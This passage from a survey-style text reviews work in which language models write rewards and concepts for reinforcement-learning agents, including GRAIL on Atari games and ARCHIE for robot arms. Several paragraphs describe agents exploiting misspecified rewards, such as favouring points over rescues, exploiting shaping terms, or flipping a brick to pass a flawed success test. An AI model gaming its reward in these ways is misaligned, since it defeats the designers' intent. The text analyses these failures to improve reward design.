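A manual can supply knowledge that neither the score nor the object list contains. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) used language models to turn the instruction manuals of Atari games into additional rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that these rewards supplement the environment reward instead of replacing it. An agent could therefore still learn from the score even if its manual-based reward returned 0 at every step, as the faulty reward in Freeway did.

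The result depends on the manual, though. A model that turns Atari's Kangaroo manual into a reward has to set the value of a rescue relative to that of a strawberry, which the manual doesn't specify. Emunds and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using a separate reward for each skill.

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, relied on what the language model had learned in training. Their model divides a task into subgoals, such as picking up a key and unlocking a door, and judges after each step whether the agent has achieved one. The agent gets an extra reward whenever the model judges that it has. This method needs no reward formula, so a reviewer has none to check, and the agent is rewarded by mistake if the model wrongly judges a subgoal achieved. They compared the model's judgments with a person's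 on 256 steps from a small game and called the results promising, but did not use the judgments to train an agent.

### "Left of" in three games

So far, the relations have had a fixed meaning. Even a simple one such as "left of" can require a different definition in each game. *GRAIL*, published in 2026 by a group that includes two of the designers of SCoBots, gives these examples:

| Game | When the player counts as "left of" an object |
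|---|---|
| Kangaroo | The ladder is to the right and on the same floor |
| Seaquest | The diver is to the right, at any depth |
| Skiing | The midpoint between the next two flags is to the right |

GRAIL's agents learn these meanings from play. GRAIL extends BlendRL, and agents in both systems choose actions partly by logical rules about such concepts. In GRAIL, a small neural network for each concept takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A person had to write these functions for each game in BlendRL.

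A language model first writes a general version of each concept. Training then penalizes the agent for deviating from that version, which prevents the agent from swapping "left" and "right", for example.

The penalty can fade during training, so that the reward increasingly determines the meaning. In Skiing, the agent that started from Claude's version learned that "left of a flag" applies mainly while the flag is still ahead, when there is time to steer.

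The agents first learned the concepts in simplified games without enemies, where only major achievements such as reaching the joey earned a reward. The average returns in two of the games were:

| Source of the concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 3,683 | 983 |
| Learned from play alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GPT-4o's version, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's version, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
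| GRAIL, starting from GPT-4o's version | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL, starting from Claude's version | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, the agents needed both the language model's version and their own experience to get close to the expert's concepts. In Seaquest, learning from play alone worked about as well. The Skiing results were close. Learning improved on Claude's version (−5,021 against −5,388) but not on GPT-4o's (−5,253 against −5,171). Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the strength of the penalty chosen for the best result.

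The researchers then froze the concepts and trained the rest of the agent in the full games. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return of all methods, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game. BlendRL with the expert's concepts reached it 3.48 times. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers, which is the goal. GRAIL with GPT-4o did so 1.05 times per game.

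The SCoBots results left open whether the score in Kangaroo favors fighting over climbing. The Kangaroo result here is better evidence that the two aims conflict, because the agent with the highest return made less than a quarter as many rescues as BlendRL. During this stage, completing a level earned 20 points and every other reward counted as 1, so about 20 other rewards were worth as much as a rescue.

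GRAIL learns concepts for the policy, so a better definition of "left of" helps the agent decide where to go but doesn't change the reward for getting there. Learning a reward's concepts the same way would be risky, because the agent could then increase its reward by changing what a concept means. GRAIL's failures show how this might happen. Some agents learned a version of "on the ladder" that was biased toward the top floor, probably because reaching it earned a large reward.

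An anonymous referee, in the Neurosymbolic AI Journal's *Review of "GRAIL"*, objects that the agents don't discover concepts. The list of concepts and the rules that use them are fixed in advance, and play only determines where each concept applies. The referee recommends a major revision and suggests giving some concepts the wrong starting version to find out how much of the result comes from the language model. The objection implies that GRAIL can correct a badly defined concept but can't add a missing one.

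### Does the missing concept move to the prompt?

Language models do fill some gaps. OCALM's Skiing description mentions trees, but the model itself added a penalty for getting close to one. Ma and colleagues (a different group from Eureka's) sorted the terms in 200 Gran Turismo rewards written by a language model. The common kinds included progress, collisions, leaving the track, clean overtaking and closing the gap to the car ahead. The human designers of GT Sophy had also chosen most of these. Another common kind rewarded staying near the center of the track, although the fastest line through a curve usually runs from one edge to the other.

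Adding terms does not always improve a reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each new shaping term gives the agent something else to exploit, as the reward for paddle contacts in Pong may have done. A language model can write ten plausible terms in seconds, but a person then has to check each one and how they interact.

Much of the designer's work moves to writing the prompt, because a person still has to know which facts about the game matter. Kaufmann and colleagues added facts to the public game descriptions that the model would otherwise have lacked. They explained which of the two chickens the player controls, and that the skier stays at the same height on the screen while everything else moves up. The second fact keeps the model from measuring downhill speed by the skier's own position, a mistake that may have affected the human-written Skiing reward.

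*Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) presents ARCHIE, a system that uses GPT-4 to write rewards for robot arms in one attempt. The user has to describe explicitly when the task has succeeded and when it has failed, including the geometry, because the researchers consider this too hard to infer from the simulation's code. GPT-4 turns the description into a success test, a failure test and a set of intermediate reward terms.

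ARCHIE does not rely on GPT-4 to choose good weights for these terms. Turcato and colleagues show why with an agent that has to move to a target and earns a constant bonus minus its distance from it. With a bonus of 1 the agent learned well, but with a bonus of 10 it learned much worse, although the extra 9 points are the same everywhere. They therefore add a final reward for success:

$$R_F = 10\,T\,\max\Big(\sum_k r^{k+},\,1\Big)$$

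*T* is the maximum number of steps, and the sum covers the positive reward terms at the moment of success. If an episode lasts up to 150 steps and these terms add up to 2, success earns 3,000. The agent can't have collected more than 300 from these terms along the way, provided their sum never exceeded 2. An arm that keeps holding a brick for the grasp reward would gain far more by letting go and completing the stack.

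The formula protects against bad weights but makes a bad success test more harmful. If the user describes success as "the brick is at least 3 centimeters above the table" and the code measures the brick's bottom face, flipping the brick now earns ten times as much as everything else combined. Popov and colleagues made the same omission, but in a formula instead of a sentence. A sentence is easier for a non-programmer to check, but this one is less exact because it doesn't state which point on the brick the code will measure.

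The model is also limited by the data available to it. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a language model adds terms for a user's preferences to an existing task reward. Its instructions allow only variables that the simulation's code already defines. This keeps the model from inventing quantities, but it also excludes preferences that those variables can't express. *Reward-Zero* (2026) describes a related difficulty, that the words in a description may not match what the agent observes.

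OCALM, Eureka and ARCHIE all used versions of GPT-4, so their error rates are weak evidence about 2026 models. A newer model would probably make fewer sign errors and might catch a gate check that omits the skier's height. It could also prompt the user to specify whether the skier has to finish. But better programming would not help if the simulation has no variable for something that matters, such as unrest in the COVID task.
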